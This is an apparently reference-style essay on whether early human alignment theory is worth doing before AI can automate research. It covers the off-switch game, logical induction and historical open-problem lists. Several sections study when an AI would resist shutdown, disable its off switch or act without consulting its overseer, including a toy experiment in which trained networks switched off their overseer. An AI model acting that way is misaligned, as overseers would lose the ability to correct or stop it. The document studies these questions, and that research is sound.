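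METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but this figure is for one agent on well-specified tasks, mostly in software. People who predict a fiftyfold speed-up expect most of it to come from running many copies, which helps much more with some kinds of research than with others.

Waiting also assumes that a trend will continue. *Simulations* (2012), a paper on the pitfalls of computer simulation, uses the same 26-month constant to decide when not to compute, and warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation that will fail at some point. Extrapolations about AI are even less reliable. METR's note gives the example of a well-known forecasting model in which one poorly known number, the rate at which time-horizon growth accelerates, can move the predicted arrival of AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050. People who stopped work expecting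 help in 2028 could lose 22 years.

### Adding labour and multiplying it

The forum post on crunch time describes two models of early work. In the additive model, a theory needs a certain amount of research. People do some of it, AI does much more, and everyone hopes the total is enough. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge the AI's work, and they get more out of it the better they understand the subject.

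The following example, with numbers invented for this reference, illustrates the size of the difference. Twenty researchers work on a theory for two years, which makes 40 researcher-years. AI then works on it for one year at fifty times the team's rate, which adds another 1,000 by the deadline. Nobody knows how much work the theory needs, but suppose the total is log-uniform between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years, meaning that it is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range (10 to 100, 100 to 1,000, and so on). The chance that W researcher-years are enough is then (log₁₀ W − 1)/4.

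| What the early work does | Researcher-years by the deadline | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 50.0% |
| Adds its 40 researcher-years to the total | 1,040 | 50.4% |
| Supplies a better formulation, which doubles the AI's speed | 2,000 | 57.5% |
| Supplies a misleading formulation, which halves the AI's speed | 500 | 42.5% |

The last two rows leave out the 40 researcher-years themselves, which would change the results by less than a percentage point.

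If early work only adds to the total, two years of effort by twenty people raise the chance of finishing by 0.4 points, before counting what else they could have done. The AI would have done the same amount in about two weeks. Early work is therefore close to redundant in this case, and more so if the AI is faster. At five hundred times the team's rate, the gain falls to about 0.04 points, while the gain from doubling the AI's speed stays at 7.5 points. A formulation that made the AI only 4% faster would raise the chance of finishing as much as the team's two years of work.

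Early work matters far more if the AI is slow. If AI works at only twice the team's rate, it does 40 researcher-years of work in its year, as many as the team has already done, and the early work raises the chance of finishing from 15% to about 23%. Nobody has measured how fast AI systems can do alignment theory, and METR's factor of 1.9 for Anthropic applies to benchmark scores.

In this model, the harm from a misleading formulation equals the benefit from a good one, so early work that is equally likely to help or mislead gains nothing on average. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie raised this worry under Nesov's post. He argued that if current agent foundations research is fundamentally flawed, giving it to future AIs could entrench bad ideas, and people might do better to leave less guidance of higher quality, perhaps on methodology or verification. The harm shrinks if somebody notices the mistake.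 If the AI drops the bad formulation after three months and works at full speed from then on, the loss is about 1.5 points instead of 7.5. Researchers have begun to test by experiment whether people's starting ideas help or hinder automated researchers.

### What the claim depends on

The redundancy claim fits Fermat's Last Theorem well because that problem had several features that most alignment theory lacks.

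Claude's goal fitted on one line, and mathematicians had known it for nearly four centuries. Nobody has written a one-line goal like that for "what is an agent?", and doing so would answer much of the question.

Defenders of the claim can reply that AI good enough to finish the theory will also be good enough to find the right question. That may be true. If the AI would have found the better formulation by itself after a month, having it from the start is worth only about 0.5 points, hardly more than the extra labour. If the AI would have needed six months, it is worth about 3 points, and if the AI would never have found it, the full 7.5. So the dispute is mostly about how well AI systems choose definitions and has little to do with how fast they work afterwards.

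The example assumes that one kind of labour can stand in for another, so a researcher-year counts the same whoever does the work and whatever the work is. But AI is much better at some kinds of research than at others, and METR found that time horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude. In its January note, METR estimated that they were about the same for mathematics as for software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision.

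Suppose half the work on a theory is proving things, which AI does fifty times faster than people, and the other half is choosing definitions, which it does only twice as fast. The AI would then complete the whole theory less than four times as fast as people would. A year of human work on the proofs would save the AI about a week, while a year on the definitions would save it six months. In an essay on strategy for alignment research, David Demitri Africa similarly expects that as the cost of carrying out research falls, the returns to senior researchers with good taste and a sense of direction will rise sharply.

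A commenter on the crunch-time post doubted that such human supervision would hold AI back for long. The commenter thought someone with a favourite problem would do better to work on scalable oversight, so that people could safely use more powerful models on every problem at once. The reply was that, without the basic science in question, nobody can say whether such methods keep the risk of catastrophe constant. Neither disputed that some human contributions are worth far more than the time they take would suggest.

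"Fifty times the team's rate" could mean twenty AI researchers that each think fifty times faster than a person, or a thousand that each think at human speed. The difference matters when some steps must wait for others. Suppose a theory needs ten steps, each of which depends on the one before and would take a person a year. The fast researchers would finish in about ten weeks, but the thousand slower ones would take ten years because only one could work at a time.

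If agents are several times faster than people, the truth is probably somewhere in between. At five times human speed, the ten steps take two years. If people have already done two of them, the remaining eight take a little over nineteen months, so their two years of work saved nearly five months, compared with two weeks under the additive model. On a short timeline, five months might matter a great deal.

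The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is also a long chain, but Claude finished it in 11 days, partly because the theorems could be stated before they were proved. The agents kept a shared graph of theorem statements and the links between them, so one agent could prove a theorem from results that others had stated but not yet proved. A theorist who is still looking for the right definition cannot work this way, because later steps can't be stated until earlier ones have settled what their terms mean. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* puts most agent foundations work in this serial category, on the grounds that a central problem blocks the rest and nobody understands it well enough to divide it up.

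A cleverer researcher might need fewer steps, or see from the start that two of them are unnecessary. This is one reason it is hard to say how much of the work on a theory must be done in sequence, and people usually find out afterwards.

Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem could be checked without a human having to understand its 13 million lines. Lean verified the proof, and a separate program confirmed that the theorem it proved was the same as Mathlib's statement. Lean can also check proofs in alignment theory, but there is no agreed statement to compare the results with, and choosing the definitions is a fuzzy task.

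*Desiderata* gives an example from mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Many researchers entered the field a few years ago and often produced impressive results by explaining 40–60% of some behaviour, as measured by their usual metric. Understanding what people cared about may have required explaining 99% or more. The field corrected itself, partly because other researchers objected. If AI produces such work a hundred times faster and people don't get better at judging it, critics will have a much harder time keeping up, and some of the AI's 1,000 researcher-years won't count, without anyone knowing which.

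### When different kinds of work are worth most

The philosopher Toby Ord (2014) considered the same problem more generally in an essay on when to work on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. His reason for delay is what he calls nearsightedness, which means that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see its shape. He did not assume that machines would do the work later. Someone who spends a decade making AI safer might learn that she worked on the wrong part of the problem, that others would have done the work anyway, or that later tools would have made it easy. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time he was writing had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

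That is the redundancy claim in a milder form, with much the same factor of ten that Segerie later gave for long-horizon research on short timelines. But Ord thought that some kinds of work gain from being early, and might be worth ten times as much:

- Course setting, which is finding out that a field is heading the wrong way and turning it. The earlier it happens, the less effort goes in the wrong direction.
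- Self-improvement, such as a degree, which pays off for as long as the person goes on using it.
- Growth, when labour now produces more labour later, for example by bringing other people into a field.

He also argued for beginning some research early because of serial depth, the need to finish one stage before starting the next, though he was least certain about this reason. The examples he knew from business suggested a lead of a couple of years at most.

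Ord was writing when a survey of experts put even odds on roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among the most prominent researchers. On that timeline, he recommended spending the next decade mostly on direction and capacity and leaving much of the specialist research for later. If the timeline is two or three years, the case for doing specialist research now is stronger. Nearsightedness matters less because the systems people worry about are close to the ones they can already study. Growth matters less because it has little time to compound. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) reports that the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the money and staff for AI safety, has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, it would grow by 21–56% in two years.

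Course setting keeps more of its value than either. Its value depends on how much work will follow in the chosen direction, and if AI is about to do most of the research, nearly all of that work is still to come. In the worked example, 96% of the labour takes place after the people have finished. Finding a better formulation of a theoretical question is course setting in Ord's sense. But a theorist who spends two years proving things within an existing formulation is doing specific research, to which Ord's discount applies.

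Ord also allowed for early research done for its indirect benefits. Some of it shows whether a risk is credible or which parts deserve attention, and some gives a field enough academic standing to attract more people. Forethought similarly argues that postponing all work aimed at long timelines has a downside, because later researchers use past insights to decide where to look.

After publishing the essay, Ord added an argument from his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt. If the risk arrives sooner than expected, people will have done less work on it, so each unit of that work counts for more. This favours some direct research now as a hedge. In the worked example, suppose there is a one in ten chance that the deadline comes before the AI's year of research. The team's 40 researcher-years are then the only work done, and they raise the chance of finishing from zero to 15%. Averaged over both cases,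 the early labour adds nearly 2 percentage points to the chance of finishing, instead of 0.4, even if it never improves the AI's work.

### Routine lemmas and engineering

The redundancy claim holds best for work that somebody has already specified, that splits into independent parts and that a machine can check. Formalising a known proof is the clearest example. Proving routine lemmas, the minor results that a theorist needs to prove a theorem and is fairly sure are true, is another. Much of the engineering behind experiments also qualifies, such as writing code to train a small model and plot the results, as long as a person decides what to measure. In a comment under Nesov's post, Nikola Jurkovic lists delaying engineering-heavy projects until engineering is cheap as one way priorities change when AI agents are due to take over the work. Africa would go further and stop funding implementation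 capacity altogether.

Theorists still have reason to try proving some lemmas before any deadline, because the attempt often shows them what is wrong with a definition. If something that should obviously be true of agents turns out to be false under a proposed definition of an agent, the theorist learns this early enough to act on it, which later work would not allow. But theorists no longer have to do the proving themselves. In a small trial, Anthropic researchers used AI agents on three ordinary consumer subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, which says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The agents finished in three days. A theorist who can write a conjecture formally could try out several definitions in the time that proving one lemma by hand used to take.

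## What makes a theoretical problem ready to hand over

An AI system can try to prove a conjecture only after somebody has written one down, and most questions in alignment theory start out much less precise. They begin as an informal worry, a reason to expect trouble without agreement on what would resolve it. A problem statement adds the conditions a solution must meet, usually in ordinary words. A formalism replaces those words with exact definitions and lets people set verifiable subgoals, which are steps they can check without judging the whole solution. The last stage is the modelling assumption that connects the formalism to real AI systems.

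Researchers have taken at least one question through all of these: will an AI let people switch it off?

### From a worry to a problem statement

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing mentioned turning off the power at strategic moments as a way to keep intelligent machines subservient. That would work only if the machines allowed it. Some people have argued that an AI has no reason to resist unless somebody programs it to preserve itself, but Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that self-preservation serves almost any objective. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it's switched off.

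The concern that an AI might resist being switched off is reasonable, but it is too vague to serve as an instruction. An AI system told to make sure that AI tolerates an off switch could return a hundred pages, and two experts could disagree about whether it had succeeded.

*The shutdown problem* (2024), a philosophy paper, states the problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The competence requirement rules out a machine that never does anything, and the ban on causing the pressing rules out an agent that misbehaves on purpose to get people to switch it off. The paper also proves three theorems, which suggest that an agent that meets a few harmless-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing, even when it has to give something up to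 do so. Anyone who takes up the problem therefore knows that a solution probably has to break one of those conditions.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a formal model of a robot considering a single action that has some value U to a person. U is positive if the action would help her and negative if it would harm her. The robot's goal is to maximise U, but it does not know what U is. It can act immediately without consulting her, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer, which means it announces the action and waits for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

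Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the person always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot does best by leaving the switch alone, even without a rule telling it to obey, because the person has information it lacks.

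Now suppose that she errs with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

This is more than 2 when e is below 0.4. Once e exceeds 0.4, the robot does better by acting without asking. The threshold is the robot's chance of being wrong if it acts on its best guess, so in this example it should defer only to someone who errs less often than it does. If it were 99% sure the action was good, it would defer only to a person who erred less than 1% of the time.

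Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general theorem about a person who always judges rightly, meaning that she allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. Whatever the robot believes about U, deferring is never worse than its best alternative. If it gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, deferring is strictly better, by a margin of

Δ = min( E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) ).

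P is the probability the robot assigns to an event, and E is the robot's expected value. The two quantities are the good that the person would allow and the harm that she would prevent, and the margin is the smaller of them. In the example they are 6 and 4, so the margin is 4, which is the difference between the average from deferring, 6, and the average of U, 2. The proof is that deferring always yields the larger of U and 0, so its average can't be lower than 0 or the average of U.

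People make mistakes, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a noisily rational person, who allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). She errs often when U is close to 0 and rarely when a lot is at stake, and a larger β makes her less reliable. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the margin becomes

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

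Here π′ is the rate at which her chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The incentive to defer therefore grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the person's sensitivity to what is good for her. It shrinks when the robot is confident and she overrules it often. People sometimes want this incentive to be weak. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

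A robot that is certain which option is best has no reason to defer to a fallible person, because deferring would sometimes lead to a worse option. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same result in a different model.

Once the off-switch game was defined, other people could work on it. The original analysis of human error covered only normally distributed beliefs and one kind of mistake, so an obvious next step was to solve the game for other beliefs and mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) did this for arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary human irrationality. Readers could check its solution without deciding whether the game was a good model.

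### What a proof checker could certify

Lean could easily check a proof of the theorem. Someone would define U as a random quantity with a finite average, define the three options, and ask for a proof that deferring is never worse. An AI system could probably write that proof in minutes.

This would be worth doing because the 2016 paper contains small errors. Its formula for a robot that knows U exactly swaps the cases of positive and negative U, and its sketch of the normal-distribution proof makes a similar swap. The main results still hold, but Lean would reject those steps. Lean would also reject the paper's claim that deferring is optimal for a robot that is certain of U only if the person is rational, because a robot certain that U is exactly 0 loses nothing by deferring to anybody.

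A proof in Lean could not show that real systems and people fit the game. A real AI system might not maximise anything, let alone a person's good. The person might press the button out of panic. The game also has only one decision, whereas an AI agent makes thousands. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that in their game the person is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot had another source, it might do better to disable the switch, get the information, and then decide for itself.

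The philosopher Sven Neth (2025) examines the assumptions in more detail in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. He assumes for the sake of argument that it makes sense to model AI systems as following decision rules, though he notes that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to one. Even with that assumption, he finds two ways the guarantee can fail.

An AI might not want the information. The theorem resembles the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 result that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average. Good's proof assumes a decision-maker who maximises expected utility and is certain to update by conditionalisation, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. An agent that gives extra weight to worst cases may rationally avoid evidence that could mislead it. Exact conditionalisation is also computationally intractable,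 so a real system would at best approximate it. If the system gives any probability to updating wrongly, then in some situation it does best to turn down free information.

The person's answer might also mislead. In Neth's example, an AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and its estimate of the value to her is spread evenly between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40. If her answer always reflects what she wants, asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her answer is wrong with probability ε, because Rob mishears or Alice is deceiving herself, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob books without asking when ε is more than about 1.2%. For any error rate above zero, Rob will skip the question if it is confident enough that Alice wants the booking.

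The 1.2% threshold depends on what kind of mistakes Alice makes. Neth assumes she is as likely to err about a terrible hotel as about one she hardly minds. If she is noisily rational, with β = 2, she gives the wrong answer about 2.8% of the time, more than twice the threshold. But her mistakes are mostly about hotels that make little difference to her, so asking is still worth about 40.4 and Rob asks. No proof can determine which kind of mistake people make when they oversee AI systems, though psychologists might be able to.

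Designers cannot write down exactly what people want, and the hope behind the game was that a robot unsure of its goal would still defer to people. Neth's more serious point is that once answers can mislead, whether the robot defers depends on its starting beliefs about what people want, and those are presumably just as hard to get right. Rob might be quite sure that people would accept a climate fix that turns the sky permanently orange, and go ahead. Neth describes a dilemma for anyone who hopes to prove that AI will be beneficial. Interesting theorems require strong assumptions that may not hold for real systems, and theorems with weaker assumptions apply widely but prove little.

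*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that deference can fail even when the person is perfectly rational. In its example, a person wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs the old or new version of its operating system, and only the AI knows which version its code is for. Old code on the old system is worth +3, new code on the new system is worth +5, and new code on the old system crashes the computer, which is worth −5. All the combinations are equally likely. If the AI always asked before running its code, a person with the old system would refuse, because saying yes would give her +3 half the time and −5 the other half. The AI does better by running old code without asking and asking only about new code, which gains 0.75 on average over always asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had mentioned differences in information as a reason to have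 an off switch, since the person may know something that the robot doesn't, but the robot may also know something that she doesn't.

These papers each changed an assumption of the original theorem and worked out what followed, and none found an error in the theorem itself. This kind of work is much easier when the assumptions are explicit. An AI system could vary the assumptions faster than people do, but people would still have to decide which variations resemble real overseers and real AI.

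### A case where the criterion was much of the work

The off-switch game is easy to define, but for logical uncertainty, the difficult part was finding a definition. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow doubt about a calculation that nobody has done yet. It requires that if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Every statement implies a true mathematical one, so a perfect reasoner would have to be as sure of that digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

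*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) studies how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that have not yet been proved or disproved. It names as a major obstacle that it was not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution. Researchers had instead listed properties that a good reasoner should have, and the paper collects 17 of them. Nobody could have handed over this list as a problem to solve, because no method can have all 17. For instance, no computable method can both be logically consistent in the limit and become certain of every general claim as it sees more and more confirming examples.

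Garrabrant and colleagues replaced the list with one criterion, which borrows the language of a stock market. Its parts are:

- A market, which is a computable rule that gives every sentence of a formal language a price between 0 and 1 on each day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents 75% confidence.
- A deductive process, which is a program that publishes a finite set of sentences each day and never withdraws any. On day n it might publish every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
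- A trader, which has a strategy for each day. The strategy fixes how many shares to buy or sell as a continuous function of the prices up to and including that day's. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can write out the strategy for day n in a time that grows no faster than some polynomial in n.

On day n, a trader's cash and shares have one value for each way of labelling sentences true or false that is consistent, under propositional logic, with what the deductive process has published so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, over all days and labellings, are bounded below but not above. A market meets the logical induction criterion, and so is a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

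If the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader can exploit it by buying one share a day. The trader risks only a limited sum before the deductive process publishes the theorem, and every share it buys afterwards gains 50 cents at once, so its winnings have no limit. A gambler who doubles the stake after every loss does not exploit the market, because the possible losses have no limit. Winning a large but fixed amount does not count as exploitation either.

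The continuity requirement handles self-reference. For example, a sentence could be true exactly when its own price today is under 50 cents. A trader that could buy below 50 cents and sell at 50 cents or more would trade at every price. A continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at another must make no trade at some price in between, so the market can settle there.

Garrabrant and colleagues then proved that a computable logical inductor exists for any deductive process. They had designed their algorithm to have only two of the 17 properties, computability and resistance to exploitation, and ten others followed from the criterion. The proofs show that if the prices lacked the property, some trader could get rich. For example, prices must eventually settle down, because otherwise a trader holding at most one share could profit forever by repeatedly buying it when the price was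 low and selling it when the price was high. Each property is the kind of verifiable subgoal an AI system could now attempt, but nobody could have set these subgoals before the criterion existed.

The criterion also rules out a known false solution, which is to give every sentence probability 0, search through all possible proofs, and change a sentence's probability to 1 when a proof turns up. This method is eventually right about every theorem, but it is no use before a proof is found. It fails the criterion because a trader who can generate theorems faster than the deductive process proves them would buy shares in them for nothing and make unlimited profit.

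Logical inductors are far from practical reasoners. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm has "abysmal runtime" and can't direct its effort towards a question that someone cares about. The guarantees also mostly concern the long run. If someone replaced the prices on the first billion days with nonsense, the market would still meet the logical induction criterion. Theorems about logical inductors therefore imply nothing about what an AI system believes at a particular time. Proving something about those beliefs would require a criterion that applies after a limited amount of thinking, and finding one would be a good problem to leave for an AI system.

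### Contact with real systems

Critics of agent foundations think that this gap is typical of the field. One of them compares the field to string theory, which concerns energies far beyond the reach of any experiment. The critic argues that agent foundations studies idealised superintelligent systems, uses people and existing AI mainly as cases its models should fit, and makes no testable predictions about current systems. Early computer science also developed its mathematics before it had machines, but its founders could expect to build them and test the theory.

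A researcher in the field replied that he wants a general theory of agency, which should make testable predictions about present systems. Another denied that most of the work reasons about idealised superintelligence, and pointed to a successful prediction about language models. The prediction used Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, from the 1960s, which considers every program that could have generated the data and gives more weight to the shorter ones. It was that language models would do fairly well, without special training, on data drawn from the distribution this weighting defines, and an experiment apparently bore it out. The researcher who made the prediction called the evidence very loose, which seems right. People with no interest in agent foundations might also have expected language models to be good at spotting simple patterns, and the result concerns learning rather than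 goals.

Defenders also reply that theory can be useful without making predictions. Many AI safety experimenters study problems that theorists identified years earlier, such as AI systems resisting shutdown. This is true, but it mostly shows the value of informal worries and problem statements, since an experimenter can test whether a model resists shutdown without knowing any theorem about the off-switch game.

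Some theoretical work is tested on small trained systems. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) takes up an idea from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and studies a simulated "child" that a "mother" oversees. It derives a threshold for when the child gains by switching her off. In its training world, this happens when the reward for care is less than about 0.82 times the child's own reward. The paper then trains small neural networks in the same world. When the child's own reward was high, all five networks in each condition labelled STOP often switched the mother off, whereas in the correction conditions the probability of doing so rounded to zero. Such an experiment can show whether training produces the behaviour that the mathematics predicts, which is not guaranteed. Because the toy world is built to match the definitions, it cannot show that they fit anything outside it.

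Researchers could test the off-switch game on language models in much the same way. They would give AI agents tasks that vary in how clear the user's wishes are and how reliable the user's past approvals have been, then count how often the agents ask before acting. If the game describes these agents, they should ask more when the user's wishes are unclear and less when the user is unreliable. If they ask equally often in every case, the theorem is still true but does not apply to them. A match with the game's predictions would be weaker evidence than a mismatch, because the much more capable systems people worry about might behave differently.

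The critics are largely right about the record, but it is less clear that the subject can't be tested. Now that AI agents can run the experiments, theorists have little excuse for not trying.

### Four questions to ask of an agenda

A reader can judge whether a theoretical agenda is ready for AI systems without following its proofs, mainly by checking whether an outsider could tell if a proposed answer solves the problem. Most problems on a mathematician's published list easily meet this standard, but "understand agency" does not. The standard matters because an AI system has only what people wrote down, and the people checking its work may not be the ones who posed the problem.

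It also helps if a partial answer is useful. If an agenda is useful only once someone completes it, overseers have nothing to check for a long time, and an AI system has few signs that it is making progress.

A problem is also closer to ready when the people who set it know of a false solution, meaning an answer that meets the wording but misses the point. They can then add a condition to exclude it. If they can't think of one, they may not have looked hard enough, and an AI system searching for the easiest proof may find one first. This has already happened with formal versions of published problems that were accidentally easier than intended.

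The last question is what would show that the definition itself is wrong. It is the hardest to answer, since no proof can settle it. The answer might be an experiment, or an example that plainly should meet the definition but doesn't.

The three problems below are at very different stages.

| Question | Will an AI let people switch it off? | How should a reasoner handle logical uncertainty? | What is an agent? |
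|---|---|---|---|
| Can a stranger tell a solution from a non-solution? | Yes within the game; outside it, only by judgement | Yes, if the logical induction criterion is the goal | No |
| Does a partial answer count? | Yes, such as a result for one kind of human error | Yes, since each property is a separate theorem | Perhaps, but nobody agrees on the parts |
| Is there a known false solution? | A robot so unsure of its goal that it asks about everything | Probability 0 until a proof turns up | A definition that counts a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl |
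| What would show that the definition is wrong? | AI agents whose deference ignores both their doubts and the person's reliability | A method that meets the criterion and gives bad answers for any practical length of time | Only clashes with intuition so far |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that excess doubt reduces its usefulness more when it has many actions to choose from. Because the theorem makes more doubt look safer, designers may be tempted to build a robot that asks about everything.

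The bad answer listed for logical induction already exists. A market can produce nonsense for a billion days and still meet the criterion, so the criterion is incomplete, and anyone who hands it over should include that example.

"What is an agent?" does badly on nearly every row, but a theorist can still give it to an AI system. The theorist would have to ask for candidate definitions, each with the strongest counterexample the system can find. A person would then have to read them all, so nobody could run a thousand copies overnight and expect to know by morning which had succeeded.

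## Open-problem lists as precedents

Mathematicians have often published lists of problems for others to solve, and some of the problems were solved after the person who posed them had died. AI safety researchers have published several such lists since 2014. Nearly all the solvers so far have been people, but the lists still give some idea of which parts of a problem stay clear to someone who can't ask the poser what it meant.

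### Hilbert's problems

In August 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert gave a lecture in Paris on problems for the new century. He had time for only ten of the 23 on his published list. In *Mathematical Problems* (1902), he wrote that a problem should be clear enough to explain to a passer-by, and hard but not hopeless. A solution had to follow in a finite number of steps from exactly stated assumptions. He also considered a problem solved if someone proved that it had no solution.

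His problems met this standard to different degrees. The third was about tetrahedra, pyramids with triangular bases. Two tetrahedra with equal bases and heights have equal volumes, but the known proofs relied on a limiting process, which Gauss had regretted. In the plane, any polygon can be cut into pieces and rearranged into any other polygon of the same area. Hilbert suspected that this is not always possible with solids, and said that finding two such tetrahedra for which it is provably impossible would settle the matter. Max Dehn, who had recently taken his doctorate under Hilbert, found them within the year.

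In its modern form, Dehn's argument uses a quantity that cutting cannot change. It starts with a function f on angles for which f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b) and f(180°) = 0. Each edge of a solid contributes its length times f of the angle between the two faces that meet there, and the solid's score is the sum of these contributions. If a cut divides an edge or its angle, the contributions of the parts add up to the original. If a cut creates a new edge, the angles around it total 180° or 360°, so their contributions add up to 0. A cube has a score of 0, because f(90°) is half of f(180°). The angle between two faces of a regular tetrahedron, about 70.5°, is not a rational multiple of 180°, so some choice of f gives the tetrahedron a non-zero score. So nobody can cut up a cube and reassemble it as a regular tetrahedron. The same kind of score distinguishes the two solids in each of Dehn's pairs.

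People could understand the question without the new idea Dehn needed to answer it, but understanding the tenth problem itself took a new idea. Hilbert asked for a process that determines, in a finite number of operations, whether any given Diophantine equation has a solution. A Diophantine equation is a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, where only whole-number solutions count. For example, x² + y² = 25 has the solution x = 3, y = 4, while x² = 4y + 2 has none.

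Hilbert's tenth problem asked for a process but did not define what counts as one. Mathematicians could have recognised a working process without a definition, but proving that none exists requires an exact account of every possible process. Nobody had one until 1936, when Alonzo Church and Alan Turing published definitions that turned out to be equivalent. Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson then reduced the problem to a single missing fact about equations whose solutions grow exponentially. Yuri Matiyasevich proved that fact in 1970 using the Fibonacci numbers, which established that no such process exists.

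Together they had shown that for any set of numbers a program can list, there is a Diophantine equation, with one coefficient left blank, that has a solution exactly when the number in the blank belongs to the set. For some of these sets, no program can decide which numbers belong. A process that could determine whether any given Diophantine equation has a solution would decide membership in all of these sets, so no such process exists.

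The definition of a procedure that Hilbert's tenth problem lacked came 36 years later, from work on a different question. Church and Turing were answering one that Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had posed in 1928: whether some procedure can decide if any given statement of logic is universally valid. That question didn't define a procedure either, but it led to the definition within eight years.

It probably helped that mathematicians already agreed on examples. Everyone accepted that long division was a procedure, and the competing definitions covered the same cases. Theorists trying to define an agent disagree even about whether a thermostat is one.

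Machines working at fifty times human speed would have cut the 34 years between the definition and the answer to about eight months, but they would have shortened the 36 years before the definition only if they could also have found it.

Hilbert's sixth problem was to axiomatize the parts of physics in which mathematics matters most, starting with probability and mechanics. Kolmogorov's 1933 axioms settled the probability part. Hilbert also wanted to derive the laws of continuous matter rigorously from the motion of atoms, and in 2025 Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma claimed to have derived the equations of fluids from Newton's laws. By then physicists had replaced Newton's laws with relativity and quantum theory, which they have not unified, and nobody can say what would count as finishing the problem. In *A Sideways Look at Hilbert's Twenty-three Problems of 1900* (2000), the historian Grattan-Guinness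 thinks it was never a proper problem. He suspects that Hilbert did not know the physics very well, since Hilbert passed over electromagnetism, then a major research area.

Even questions that looked exact could be loosely worded. In his thirteenth problem, Hilbert conjectured that the solutions of the general seventh-degree equation cannot be built from continuous functions of two variables. In 1957 Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold showed that every continuous function of several variables can be built that way, so the conjecture is false as worded. But one of Hilbert's later papers suggests that he had algebraic functions in mind, and that version is still open. An AI system given only the published wording could correctly answer with the 1957 theorem and miss the question Hilbert may have meant.

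The eighth problem includes the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof, which Alpöge had found with Claude and released a day earlier. They could do so because the hypothesis was worded so exactly.

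### Erdős's problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed hundreds of problems, possibly thousands, and offered money for solutions to many of them, with more for those he thought harder. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom had trouble keeping track of which ones were solved. In early 2023 he began a list for his own use and put it on a website.

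escabeche (2024), in *You won't remember all my Erdős problems*, counted 589 problems there in April 2024, of which people had solved 159. Willems, in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, gives 1,221 problems in October 2026, with 576 resolved. The resolved share rose from 27% to 47%, but this is not a rate of progress, because the list more than doubled in between and mathematicians may have settled some of the added problems long ago.

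One $5,000 problem asks whether every set of whole numbers whose reciprocals add up to infinity must contain evenly spaced runs, such as 5, 11, 17, 23, of every length. Erdős Problems, Bloom's website, records that Bloom and Olof Sisask proved this for runs of three. It also gives a bound on the size of sets without such runs that, if proved, would settle the rest. A newcomer therefore starts with the question, several verifiable subgoals and a sufficient condition for success on one page.

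A solver doesn't need to know what Erdős was trying to achieve, because his questions don't refer to it. They use ideas that any mathematics student knows, and anyone can recognise an answer. A problem can be resolved even if Erdős guessed wrong, and 139 of the 576 resolutions in Willems's count are disproofs. Many of the problems are also machine-readable. For instance, Bloom notes on the page for problem 143 that Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures project has written it in Lean. This is a large part of why AI systems have been able to solve some of them since 2025.

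A problem that can be checked in principle may still be impossible to check in practice. Huschenbeth (2026), in the Lean community's online chat, points to problem 580, which a finite calculation would decide. The website still lists it as open, perhaps because the calculation is far too large for anyone to carry out.

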